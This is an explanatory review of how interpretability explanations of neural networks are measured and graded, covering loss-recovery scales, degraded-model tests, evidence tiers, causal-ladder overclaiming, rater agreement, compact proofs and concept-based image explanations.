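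Vaintrob's coarsest example is n-gram statistics, which predict the next word from how often it has followed the previous two or three. A personal computer can do this without a neural network. Measured from the loss of an untrained model, n-grams account for almost all of a large Llama model's reduction in loss. But they predict worse than GPT-1, and nobody would accept a table of word counts as an explanation of Llama. This is a strong objection to using the fraction of loss recovered as a measure. It is a weaker objection to the compute scale, where n-grams would score close to zero because a tiny model can match them. Vaintrob says that something like a logarithmic scale is a better guide to a language model's quality than the loss.

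At the other extreme, an explanation of exactly what the network does would have to account for noise. This noise can come from the data (such as dirt on a cat's fur or a wrong label), from which examples happened to be in the training set, and from random choices during training. Networks also have to approximate some functions. For example, a network that uses only ReLU computes straight-line pieces, so it can only come close to a smooth curve, however long it trains. Vaintrob thinks an explanation is sufficient if it identifies the ideal curve and shows how the weights approximate it.

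Vaintrob rejects the natural compromise of explaining everything that helps the network lower its loss, because the explanation would then have to describe every training example the network has memorised. Networks seem to have many parameters that they hardly need, and they can use this spare capacity to memorise individual examples, each of which lowers the training loss slightly. Measuring the loss on new data only partly solves this problem. For example, a quotation from an obscure story that a few dozen fans share online could appear in both the training data and the test data. A circuit that memorises the quotation would then lower the test loss too, although it is much less general than a circuit for facts about Paris.

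Vaintrob concludes that there is a spectrum between memorising and generalising, and that an explanation should aim for a chosen point on it. Since generality is hard to measure, he proposes using test loss as a stand-in. Researchers would compare explanations that match the model's loss equally well and prefer the better one, perhaps because it is shorter or easier to understand. They would therefore fix the coverage first and then compare something close to richness. This seems sensible, but it leaves open which loss to aim for.

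### Testing a finding on degraded versions of the model

Vaintrob also has a use for less precise versions of the model. Let M₁ be the trained model, and M₀ one that guesses at random. Between them is a series of models M_c, where c measures how complex or capable each one is. To test a finding at a chosen loss L, a researcher would:

1. measure the loss of M_c for values of c below 1
2. find the value of c at which the loss equals L
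3. run the experiment on that model

Vaintrob explained the purpose a day later in *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, after readers found the original post confusing. Experiments that change a network's internal activity nearly always damage its performance. If a change produces an interesting effect, the researcher may have found a real circuit, or may have forced parts of several circuits into something that looks like one. Ideally, the same change still produces the effect in a degraded model but does not harm that model's performance.

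Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and swapping some of its activity in an experiment raises the loss to 3.4. The researcher makes a degraded version of the model with a loss of 3.4 and repeats the swap. If the loss stays at 3.4 and the effect persists, the swap probably isn't disturbing much else that this version relies on. If the loss rises again, the swap is still disturbing other behaviour, so the finding can't yet be separated from it.

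The result depends on how the researcher degrades the model. Checkpoints are easy to use when developers publish them, but Vaintrob points out that early training often produces less general behaviour, and he wants to keep the general behaviour. He prefers a method that starts at the trained weights and mixes training steps with random steps until it reaches a nearby network with the chosen loss. He hopes the noise will remove circuits that take a lot of information to specify but hardly improve the loss, such as memorised quotations, and leave the general ones intact. He estimates that the method takes more compute than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it.

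A commenter on *Dmitry's Koan* asked why anyone would build a degraded model when the aim is to understand the original. Vaintrob compared degrading a model to heating hydrogen gas until the molecules break apart, so that a physicist can study single atoms. He argued that a researcher should degrade the model as far as possible without losing the effect, because this removes other possible causes.

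Another reader asked about abilities that appear only in large models, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit for such an ability might explain the loss well at one level of complexity and badly at higher and lower levels. Vaintrob agreed that degradation would only partly turn off many unwanted behaviours. Physicists can separate forces by temperature because the forces operate at very different scales, but he doubts that circuits in a network are so neatly separated.

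A third exchange was about how many degraded models to make. Vaintrob had suggested that one would be enough. A reader replied that if a model contains a robust circuit and two fragile ones, most degraded versions might lose one of the fragile circuits but keep the other. That is a good reason to test several versions, though it takes several times as much work.

Neither post reports an experiment that follows the procedure. The procedure assumes that a degraded model contains some of the original's circuits and few new ones. If that is wrong, the researcher learns about a different network. Vaintrob admits that loss may not be the best measure of precision, and that fine-tuning changes it unpredictably.

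### High coverage without the mechanism

A high score on either scale shows only that the replacement predicts text about as well as the model. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the mechanism, and they give an extreme example. For each input in the training data, someone makes up a separate set of weights that gives exactly the model's output on that input, and labels it the only important component there. This explanation matches every output in the training data, but it is a giant lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network.

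They rule this out with a stricter test. The output must stay almost unchanged when the components marked as unimportant are turned down, in any combination and by any amount. The lookup table fails because the components for other inputs interfere as soon as they are partly on. Their own decomposition only partly passes. When a search algorithm had 20 steps to find the most damaging combination, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.83, on a measure where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps, they differed by 25.

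The same test showed that one account of how the model closes an angle bracket was misleadingly simple. The model correctly predicted the closing bracket with only 14 pieces running, but the prediction failed completely when the search set how far the remaining pieces were turned on. Bushnaq and colleagues still found that the 14 pieces showed some of the main pathways, though the full computation was much more complicated.

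Autoencoders with similar scores can also learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports fractions of loss recovered between 0.94 and 0.98 for autoencoders whose training data varied a hundredfold in size. According to its subtitle, such functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", so a score in this range is not evidence that another training run would produce the same features.

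### High coverage without meaning

A printout of all the weights would score 100 per cent on every scale in this section. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are supposed to convey more meaning than the weights do, because people can describe their features in words. Paulo and Belrose tested whether those descriptions contain the information that gives the features their coverage.

Paulo and Belrose used a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, based on texts that activated it. Another, Llama 3 8B, read each description along with a new text and predicted how active the feature would be. The researchers adjusted these predictions so that their overall distribution matched the real one. They then put the predictions into Pythia 160M in place of the real feature values and measured the model's loss.

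With the real values, the model performed like a checkpoint trained on 25 per cent of the data. With values predicted from the descriptions, it performed like one trained on 10 to 15 per cent. Deleting the layer's output gave about the same result, so the descriptions did hardly better than an empty explanation.

The main problem was false alarms. The predictions correctly identified only about 80 per cent of the inactive features, so more than 6,000 were wrongly marked as active, compared with 32 that really were active. Even at 99 per cent, there would be over 300 false alarms. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, estimates that coherent text would require about 99.9 per cent.

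The descriptions may not be as poor as this suggests. They outperformed deletion when Paulo and Belrose used a better adjustment, which was impractical to apply in general, and stronger language models might write or read descriptions more accurately. But the experiment shows why a transcoder's coverage shouldn't be credited to the labels on its features. A label such as "male pronouns" may correctly describe when a feature is active but give too little information about when it isn't.

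### Explanations of a single task

These scales suit explanations of a whole model or a whole layer, but not of one narrow task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 Small's score, which measures how strongly the model predicts Mary over John in a set of similar sentences. The loss recovered in the example with a baseline of 10.8 was also 87 per cent, but that figure is unrelated because it measures how well the model predicts every token in ordinary text.

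Measuring the circuit's loss on ordinary text would not make them comparable. With everything outside the circuit overwritten, the model would predict most text very badly, so the circuit would score low even if the explanation of the name task were perfect. Vaintrob agrees that this kind of loss is the wrong measure for such work, and sees nothing wrong with studying the name task on the fully trained model. Precision matters again once researchers claim to have fully characterised a behaviour, and the completeness test described earlier checks that claim within the task.

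Narrow explanations could count towards coverage of the whole model if researchers could add them together. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to do this. If S₁ is the set of components that explains the output on input x₁, and S₂ the set for x₂, then running both sets together should still give the right output on each:

f(x₁ with S₁) ≈ f(x₁ with S₁ and S₂)

f(x₂ with S₂) ≈ f(x₂ with S₁ and S₂)

Researchers could then combine explanations of single inputs into an account of bracket closing, combine that with an account of pronouns, and continue until they had covered the model. This works only if each set of components can run without disturbing the others, which the stricter test checks. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough, or how much robustness would be enough. If they demand too much robustness, the test can reject intuitively correct explanations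 because the search exploits random interference between components.

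## Which scales sort explanations into grades?

Explanations of neural networks are rarely completely right, so judging them only as faithful or unfaithful discards useful information. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers mostly used this yes-or-no standard to show that one method after another was unfaithful, which takes only a single counterexample. For instance, some researchers assumed that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, and rejected any method that explained the two models differently.

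Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests, because an explanation is an approximation and must be wrong on some inputs. This is a little too strong, since an explanation can leave out details without being wrong. "It computes AND" leaves out the weights of the one-node network but is right about all four inputs. But short explanations of large networks nearly always have exceptions, and a yes-or-no test can't separate an explanation with a few exceptions from one with many.

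They suggested grading a method separately for each model and task, since it might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They also suggested grading it for each region of inputs, or even each input, so that people could rely on its explanation of a particular decision even if it fails on other inputs. They left the scale to other researchers.

Several groups have since proposed ordered scales, but none grades faithfulness the way Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind. The scales rate how much an explanation helps its user, how strong the evidence for it is, or whether its wording goes beyond that evidence.

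### How much an explanation helps its user

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) presents the Explanation Scorecard, which rates how far an explanation supports sense-making, meaning a user's own effort to work out how an AI system behaves. The scale grew out of discussions with developers in a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It has seven levels:

| Level | What the user gets | Systems in the survey |
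|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at, such as highlighted pixels | 9 |
| 2. Instances of success | Cases it got right | 3 |
| 3. Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong | 2 |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | A way to see how changes to the input would alter the output | 12 |
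| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to give feedback that improves the system and its explanations | 2 |

An explanation gets the highest level that any part of it reaches, even if it skips some lower levels. The levels only rank explanations, so Level 6 is not twice as good as Level 3.

The survey began with 165 papers on explainable AI. Only 33 of them reported on a system and showed machine-generated explanations, and these covered 34 systems. Fourteen systems have individual scores in the top two levels, though the total given in the paper's conclusion is 11. Either figure is an improvement on the early phase of the DARPA programme, when five of eleven systems offered nothing above Level 1.

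An explanation doesn't have to be true to reach a high level. One Level 4 system gave reasons for the moves of a program playing the video game Frogger. According to the survey, these reasons did not describe how the program works, but they still counted as AI reasoning.

The Scorecard doesn't consistently measure richness either. Levels 1 and 4 roughly match marked inputs and an algorithm, respectively, from the previous list of structures. But Levels 6 and 7 depend on what the user can do. The sentence "with an income of $45,000 you would have been offered the loan" reaches Level 6 because it describes a change to the input. A full set of rules for approving loans reaches only Level 4, although it conveys more structure and lets the reader work out many such sentences.

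It is also unclear whether people learn more from explanations at higher levels. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* leaves this question to future experiments, and only 11 of the 165 papers reported any experiment with human participants.

### How strong the evidence is

Mechanistic Validity is a website that sets out a framework for judging claims about mechanisms inside networks. The framework includes the *Interpretive Validity* criteria mentioned earlier. The site's main pages list no author, and there does not seem to be an accompanying paper, so the framework can be judged only on its arguments.

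The framework divides evidence into five types of validity:

- construct: whether the claimed mechanism is a coherent thing
- internal: whether experiments show that it causes the behaviour
- external: whether the result holds up elsewhere
- measurement: whether the measurements are reliable
- interpretive: whether the evidence supports the story researchers tell about the mechanism

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* then sorts claims into five tiers. Each tier requires everything in the tiers below it as well:

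| Tier | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism has a large effect on the behaviour, and a larger one than removing random parts of the same size |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism produces the behaviour by itself, matters much less for other behaviours, and gives consistent results when researchers vary the prompts, ablation method or random seed |
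| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, it appears in new kinds of prompts or another size of model, and at least two of three predictions come true |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | All five types of validity pass, researchers know what every part does, a new numerical prediction has come true, and tests show where the explanation stops holding |

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature that is active mostly on nouns. The claim that this feature represents nouns is only Proposed until somebody changes the feature and sees what happens to the model's handling of nouns. To reach the fourth tier, researchers also have to report how far the circuits from different methods overlap:

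overlap = parts in both circuits / parts in either circuit

If two circuits of 20 parts share 15, they have 25 distinct parts between them, so the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Running the same method twice with different settings doesn't count as independent evidence, because both runs could fail for the same reason.

The scale also has two verdicts outside its tiers. A claim is Underdetermined if the evidence fits several mechanisms about equally well. For example, a circuit that completes the documentation of computer programs might track variable names or might copy from a fixed position, and nobody has tried the prompts that would distinguish the two. A claim is Disconfirmed if a key prediction fails or if the mechanism turns out to be an artifact of how researchers measured it.

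Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single numerical score. A circuit with strong causal evidence from one model could get the same score as a circuit with weaker causal evidence from two families of models, although the two need different follow-up experiments. Researchers could also raise a score by collecting more evidence of only one type. A figure such as 0.73 would also suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

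These are good reasons not to average, but a tier is a summary too, and it also hides differences. The framework sets it by the weakest type of evidence:

tier = min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅)

where each c is the highest tier that one type of validity allows. A claim with unreliable measurements therefore stays at Proposed, alongside claims that nobody has tested by experiment, however good its other evidence is. To limit this problem, the framework also asks for the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim.

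A claim moves up the tiers as researchers gain better reasons to believe it. The tiers therefore don't measure faithfulness directly, and a completely faithful explanation can be in the lowest tier. For example, "It computes AND" was just as true of the one-node network before anyone checked it.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires a separate tag for the level of description. Three of the seven options are Marr's levels: implementational, algorithmic and computational. The other four are representational (for claims about what a part's activity encodes), structural, architectural and transportable. The tag is meant to stop researchers who have only located an effect from reporting that they have found an algorithm. It is the closest these scales come to recording richness, but its options have no order, so it doesn't grade richness. "Transportable" means that the same mechanism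 appears in other models, which isn't really a level of description.

### Letter grades and audits

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) sketches, in an appendix, letter grades from A to E for how close a circuit comes to having no unnecessary parts. The paper calls for shared standards and a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing each other's results after publication.

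The sketch uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement such as "this connection is necessary" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. A program would estimate how minimal the circuit is from its size and the drop in performance after removing each connection. Cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 would turn the estimate into a letter grade. A circuit whose parts are all necessary could earn an A even if the researchers had misunderstood what the parts do.

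Lan and colleagues tried a simpler audit, using a language model to check a toy explanation of a name-task circuit for ten signs of good practice. The explanation passed eight checks, including one for claiming to have found a small circuit. It failed the other two because it did not report results from several random starts or what happened when two parts were equally good candidates for removal. Such an audit checks whether a text reports the right evidence, so a badly run experiment could still pass.

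Their invented example from medicine goes deeper. A study claims to have found the parts of a model that recognise signs of a heart attack, and it measures success by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors repeat the calculation with the model's raw scores:

difference = score(urgent) − score(not urgent)

Several supposedly important parts now have almost no effect, or the opposite effect. The study used suitable prompts and comparisons, so only checking the measure itself could have revealed the mistake.

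### Whether the wording goes beyond the evidence

Another way to grade a claim is to compare its wording with the method behind it. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) do this with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An earlier taxonomy, *What's your Use Case?*, also drew on this hierarchy to split up claims about mechanisms. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the rungs are:

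| Rung | Question | Typical method | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does this activity go together with refusals? | Probes | "correlates with" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Ablation | "causally affects" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if the activity had been different? | Causal scrubbing | "encodes", "the circuit" |

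Each claim then gets a score for how far its wording outruns its method:

gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method)

Joshi and colleagues applied this to 186 claims from 50 papers, using a language model with some human checks. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent had a gap (41.1 per cent of one rung and 12.4 per cent of two). Overstated wording was about as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract. The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, averaging 64 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in applied work.

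These figures don't show that half the claims are false or that their authors meant to exaggerate. "The circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found", and Joshi and colleagues counted a cautious phrase such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". When they dropped the gaps that depended only on "the" or on conventional verbs, the rate fell to 47 per cent.

More seriously, the paper places "encodes" on two different rungs. The rules for the study put it on the third, but the paper's checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the first. A researcher who uses a probe and writes that a model "encodes" grammar has therefore overstated the result by two rungs under the study's rules, but not under the checklist. Because "encodes" is one of the most common verbs in the field, the overall rate depends heavily on which rung it is assigned to.

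*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For example, researchers who swap activity to show that a pathway matters must assume that the swap doesn't activate another pathway that is normally inactive. A high faithfulness score does not test this assumption, because either pathway could have produced the effect.

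None of the ten well-known papers reviewed had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five used a score such as faithfulness as evidence for causal claims without stating the further assumptions needed, and three more did so with some caveats. One person coded all ten, and the sample was not random.

Two people then coded another set of 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. That result means very little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where such a section would appear. They also judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, but a paper may well state assumptions in its main text that don't fit in its abstract. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point because its coder searched the main texts.

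### Two explanations on several scales

The framework's main example of a Validated claim concerns a one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. The network performs modular addition, which means it adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. According to the explanation, it does this with a Fourier algorithm, which represents numbers as waves.

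Such an algorithm treats numbers as positions on a clock with p hours. It can score each possible answer c by adding up cosines for several values of k:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

With p = 113, a = 100 and b = 20, the right answer is c = 7. This makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1, and no other answer scores as high. Several values of k are useful because with k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 6 and 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer.

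Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* lists the evidence for this claim. Researchers know which wave each neuron handles, and they confirmed a prediction that the model's confidence would rise and fall at regular intervals. The framework also counts the mechanism's failure on multiplication as a test of the claim's limits, but this test is weak because nobody would expect multiplication from a network trained only to add.

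It is also unclear how the claim got past the fourth tier, which requires the mechanism to appear in two new kinds of prompts or two sizes of model. The verdict mentions no other prompts and lists larger models as an open question. The top grade may also depend on how precisely the explanation has to match the network. The required precision decided the result when Palumbo and colleagues checked an explanation for this task. Under the framework, a claim drops to Triangulated if a numerical prediction fails, so somebody has to decide which predictions belong to the claim.

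The GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name ranks lower. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* calls it "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the model's score by itself, but three things hold it back:

- Nobody has systematically tested whether removing the circuit also damages the model's performance on other tasks.
- The 87 per cent has no margin of error.
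- Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the figure drops below 50 per cent under a different way of overwriting the other parts.

Lan and colleagues also mention a researcher who retested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original score.

The low grade seems fair, but the case study contains several errors and inconsistencies. The framework's rules don't allow the verdict "approaching", because a claim with only partial evidence for the next tier stays at its current one. The case study says in one place that the evidence fits a claim about an algorithm, and in another that this claim has no valid evidence. It also sometimes treats the 87 per cent as the damage from removing the circuit, when it is the share of performance that the circuit keeps. It cites Méloux and colleagues for rival circuits in GPT-2, although their study used small networks trained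 on logical functions. Mahale's results, which come from GPT-2 Small, would have supported the point better.

Lin and Liu judge the same circuit more harshly. They code the original paper as having no test that could have proved its assumptions wrong. One of the assumptions they list is that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, but Wang and colleagues did test this with their completeness criterion, and the circuit failed. The paper should therefore have received a higher code.

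The table compares the two explanations. The tiers are the framework's own, while the Scorecard levels and ladder gaps follow from applying the published definitions:

| Scale | Modular addition | GPT-2 name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Scorecard | Level 4 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Mechanistic Validity | Validated (within scope) | Causally suggestive |
| Causal ladder | 1 or 2 rungs too strong | 1 rung too strong |
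| Coverage | The whole network, on its only task | 87 per cent of the score on one kind of sentence |

Both explanations describe how a network decides, which is Level 4 on the Scorecard. The GPT-2 explanation arguably reaches Level 5 because it also accounts for errors, explaining why a second mention of Mary makes the model more likely to choose the wrong name. The explanation with weaker evidence can therefore score higher on how much it helps a user.

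The ladder's rungs don't match the tiers either. Ablation is a second-rung method, but the statement that heads "perform" the name task is a third-rung claim. "The network implements a Fourier algorithm" is just as strong a claim, and part of the evidence for it comes from inspecting weights without intervening. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper with similar methods whose wording was one or two rungs too strong, although several groups had replicated its findings.

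None of these scales grades an explanation on both faithfulness and richness. Mechanistic Validity comes closest. It has tiers for the evidence that a claim is true and tags for the claim's level of description, but only the tiers are ordered. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, lists faithfulness and human interpretability among five dimensions on which researchers could test methods together.

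### Whether raters agree

A grade is of little use if it depends on who gives it. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, or α, is a similar measure that works for more than two raters. The published results are:

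| Scale | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Scorecard, first round | Two people | About 50 per cent of systems |
| Causal ladder | Seven language models | α = 0.66 for methods, 0.56 for claims |
| Identification audit | Two people | κ = 0.26 to 0.56 |
| Mechanistic Validity tiers | No test reported | |
| Letter grades | No test reported | |

The Scorecard's two raters agreed poorly at first. If both had assigned each level as often as it appears in the final scores, they would have agreed by chance on about 24 per cent of systems, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.34. Agreement rose to 70 per cent after discussion, then to between 70 and 87 per cent for pairs of three raters, and finally to 100 per cent. But the raters were changing the definitions and rescoring the same systems along the way, and nobody in the study tested the finished scale on new systems.

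Some of the agreed scores still look inconsistent. The survey describes two image-retrieval systems in almost the same words. Both show heat maps and let users mark which images belong to a class, but one got Level 6 and the other Level 7.

The ladder has had a larger test of agreement, but only among language models. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, and the models reached it when rating methods but not when rating claims. All seven models chose the same rung for only 34 per cent of claims. Models trained on similar texts may share mistakes. The result also depends on the procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 53.5 per cent of claims with human oversight, which is the main result, but in only 41.9 per cent when it worked from a fixed prompt.

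In the identification audit, the two coders agreed least about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. A later recoding of the same papers matched the settled codes even less, at 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easier to recognise. They may be right, but the low agreement also means that their scale can't yet measure disclosure reliably, at least from abstracts.

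Raters would probably also disagree about some of the Mechanistic Validity tiers. On one page, the third tier requires evidence that the mechanism matters much less for other behaviours, but on another, researchers need only have partly addressed this. Careful raters could therefore grade the same claim differently depending on which page they follow.

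## Does a richer explanation have to be less faithful?

Researchers often assume that an explanation becomes less faithful as it becomes easier to understand. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write that simplifying inevitably costs faithfulness, and Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the trade-off inherent. This assumption combines three claims that need different evidence:

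- The simplification claim: a shorter account of a network loses information about it.
- The translation claim: describing a network in human concepts distorts it, because the network doesn't work with those concepts.
- The methods claim: the tools researchers have today do badly on both criteria.

The simplification claim is nearly always true, but an explanation such as "It computes AND" can lose information without becoming false. Simpler explanations also aren't always richer. Adding a description of the algorithm to a list of important parts makes an explanation longer and richer.

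A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, made the stronger argument that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time wouldn't solve the problem, because hidden structure elsewhere in the network could make the answer wrong, and ruling that out would require understanding all that detail. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can be certain of a simple explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

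### What a guarantee costs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used compact proofs to measure how difficult it is to rule out hidden structure. These proofs use an explanation of a network to guarantee its minimum accuracy. The researchers studied 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

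According to the explanation, the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 7 and 39, then 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest, so 40 contributes most to the output.

Anyone can prove a network's accuracy without an explanation, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. An explanation makes the proof shorter because it allows a program to check many inputs together. For whatever the explanation leaves out, the program has to use the values that would do the most harm. A false explanation therefore can't push the guarantee above the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed to check it:

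| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's separate pathways, each checked exhaustively | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The algorithm as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The algorithm, but with cruder arithmetic | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, partly because they rely on approximations that aren't quite true of the network. For example, some treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, although other factors also have a small effect. The guarantee was stronger for networks where this approximation was more accurate, even when the proofs were equally long. In the group of proofs with the clearest pattern, the accuracy of the approximation accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

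A tight guarantee is therefore a sign of faithfulness, but 70.2 per cent doesn't mean the explanation is 70.2 per cent true. The last two rows of the table describe the same networks and differ only in how the proof handles worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total effect is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this error by moving the shared part of two quantities into one calculation, which doubled the guarantee.

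The same problem gets worse as networks grow. Approximation errors are often small in practice, but anyone writing a proof must assume they add up in the worst way unless they can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a simple explanation of a large network could be true but impossible to prove without a lot of computation.

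Later studies made explanations richer and got better guarantees. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier research groups had proposed different algorithms for this task, but neither explanation gave a useful guarantee on its own. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In one typical case, the network has learned five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement shuffles these points the same way it shuffles the objects.

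Their checking program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and measures how far the right answer's score leads the next best one. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right too. This guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and ran three times as fast as trying every input. The guarantee was lower for the other 55 per cent, so the explanation may not fit them as well.

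*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly filled a gap in the explanation of the network that adds numbers on a clock. Nanda and colleagues had identified the algorithm, but not how the network's middle layer carries it out. According to the newer account, the layer performs numerical integration, which is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. In both cases, the added structure made the account easier to verify, which is evidence against a general trade-off between richness and faithfulness.

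### Human concepts in image classifiers

Image classifiers are a better test of the translation claim than arithmetic, because people already have the right concepts for arithmetic. Concept-based methods search a network's activity for directions that correspond to something visible, such as wheels or fur, and estimate how much each concept matters for each class.

Kumar and Ahuja asked whether such an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the network's output. They used only a simple sum:

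score for a class = Σₖ importance of concept k × amount of concept k in the image

The sum represents the step that a reader has to take from the concepts to the prediction. Earlier tests allowed more complicated calculations, which could produce the right output even if the explanation itself was poor. After turning the scores into probabilities, Kumar and Ahuja compared them with the network's probabilities p for every class:

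error = ½ Σ |p − p from the explanation|

An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the network gives 90 per cent to "dog" and 10 per cent to "cat", and the explanation gives 60 and 40 per cent, the error is 0.3 even though both give "dog" the higher probability.

They first checked the test on explanations of known quality. They used the network's own final weights as a perfect explanation, which had an error of 0. Randomising the importance scores raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. One older test still gave a perfect result after the importance scores were randomised, because it never used them. Another matched the network's choice of class on 9 per cent of images for the perfect explanation and 98 per cent for the fully random one.

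They then tested seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. Four of the results were:

| Method | Same top class as the network | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |

Choosing the same class as the network is a weak test, since ICE nearly always did so but got most of the probabilities badly wrong. On the different task of estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's answer by an average of 3.7 years.

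These results support the methods claim more than the translation claim. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to how the methods find concepts. Five of the seven look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts describe other images poorly. Having too few concepts doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the researchers allowed more, four methods barely improved or got worse on at least one measure, and only two improved steadily before levelling off.

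The perfect explanation also needs only one direction per class, taken from the network's final weights. So a very short explanation can be completely faithful here, but its directions mean little more than "evidence for a dog". The benchmark covers only the final layer and doesn't show whether meaningful concepts such as fur and ears could do equally well. It may also underrate methods like CRAFT, whose importance scores measure how much a concept affects the output and were not designed as multipliers in a sum.

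Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tried to build faithfulness into the search for concepts. Methods such as ICE and CRAFT look for a few concepts that together rebuild the network's activity. But a small error in the activity can change the prediction a lot if the final layer amplifies it. FACE therefore minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here A is the activity, W contains the concepts, and U gives the amount of each concept in each image. The first term measures how much the activity rebuilt from the concepts differs from the original. In the second term, h is the network's final layer, and KL measures how much the prediction changes when the rebuilt activity replaces the original. The probabilities are identical when KL is 0, and Kumar and Ahuja's error is at most 0.1 when KL is 0.02. The number λ sets how much weight the change in prediction gets.

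Bhusal and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly and replaced the network's activity with a version rebuilt from concepts. With CRAFT, the network recognised only 40 per cent of the trains. With FACE, it still classified every image correctly. FACE had a lower KL divergence than ICE and CRAFT on all three datasets and both networks, though the improvement ranged from slight (0.240 to 0.220) to large (0.631 to 0.296). But FACE often rebuilt the activity less accurately.

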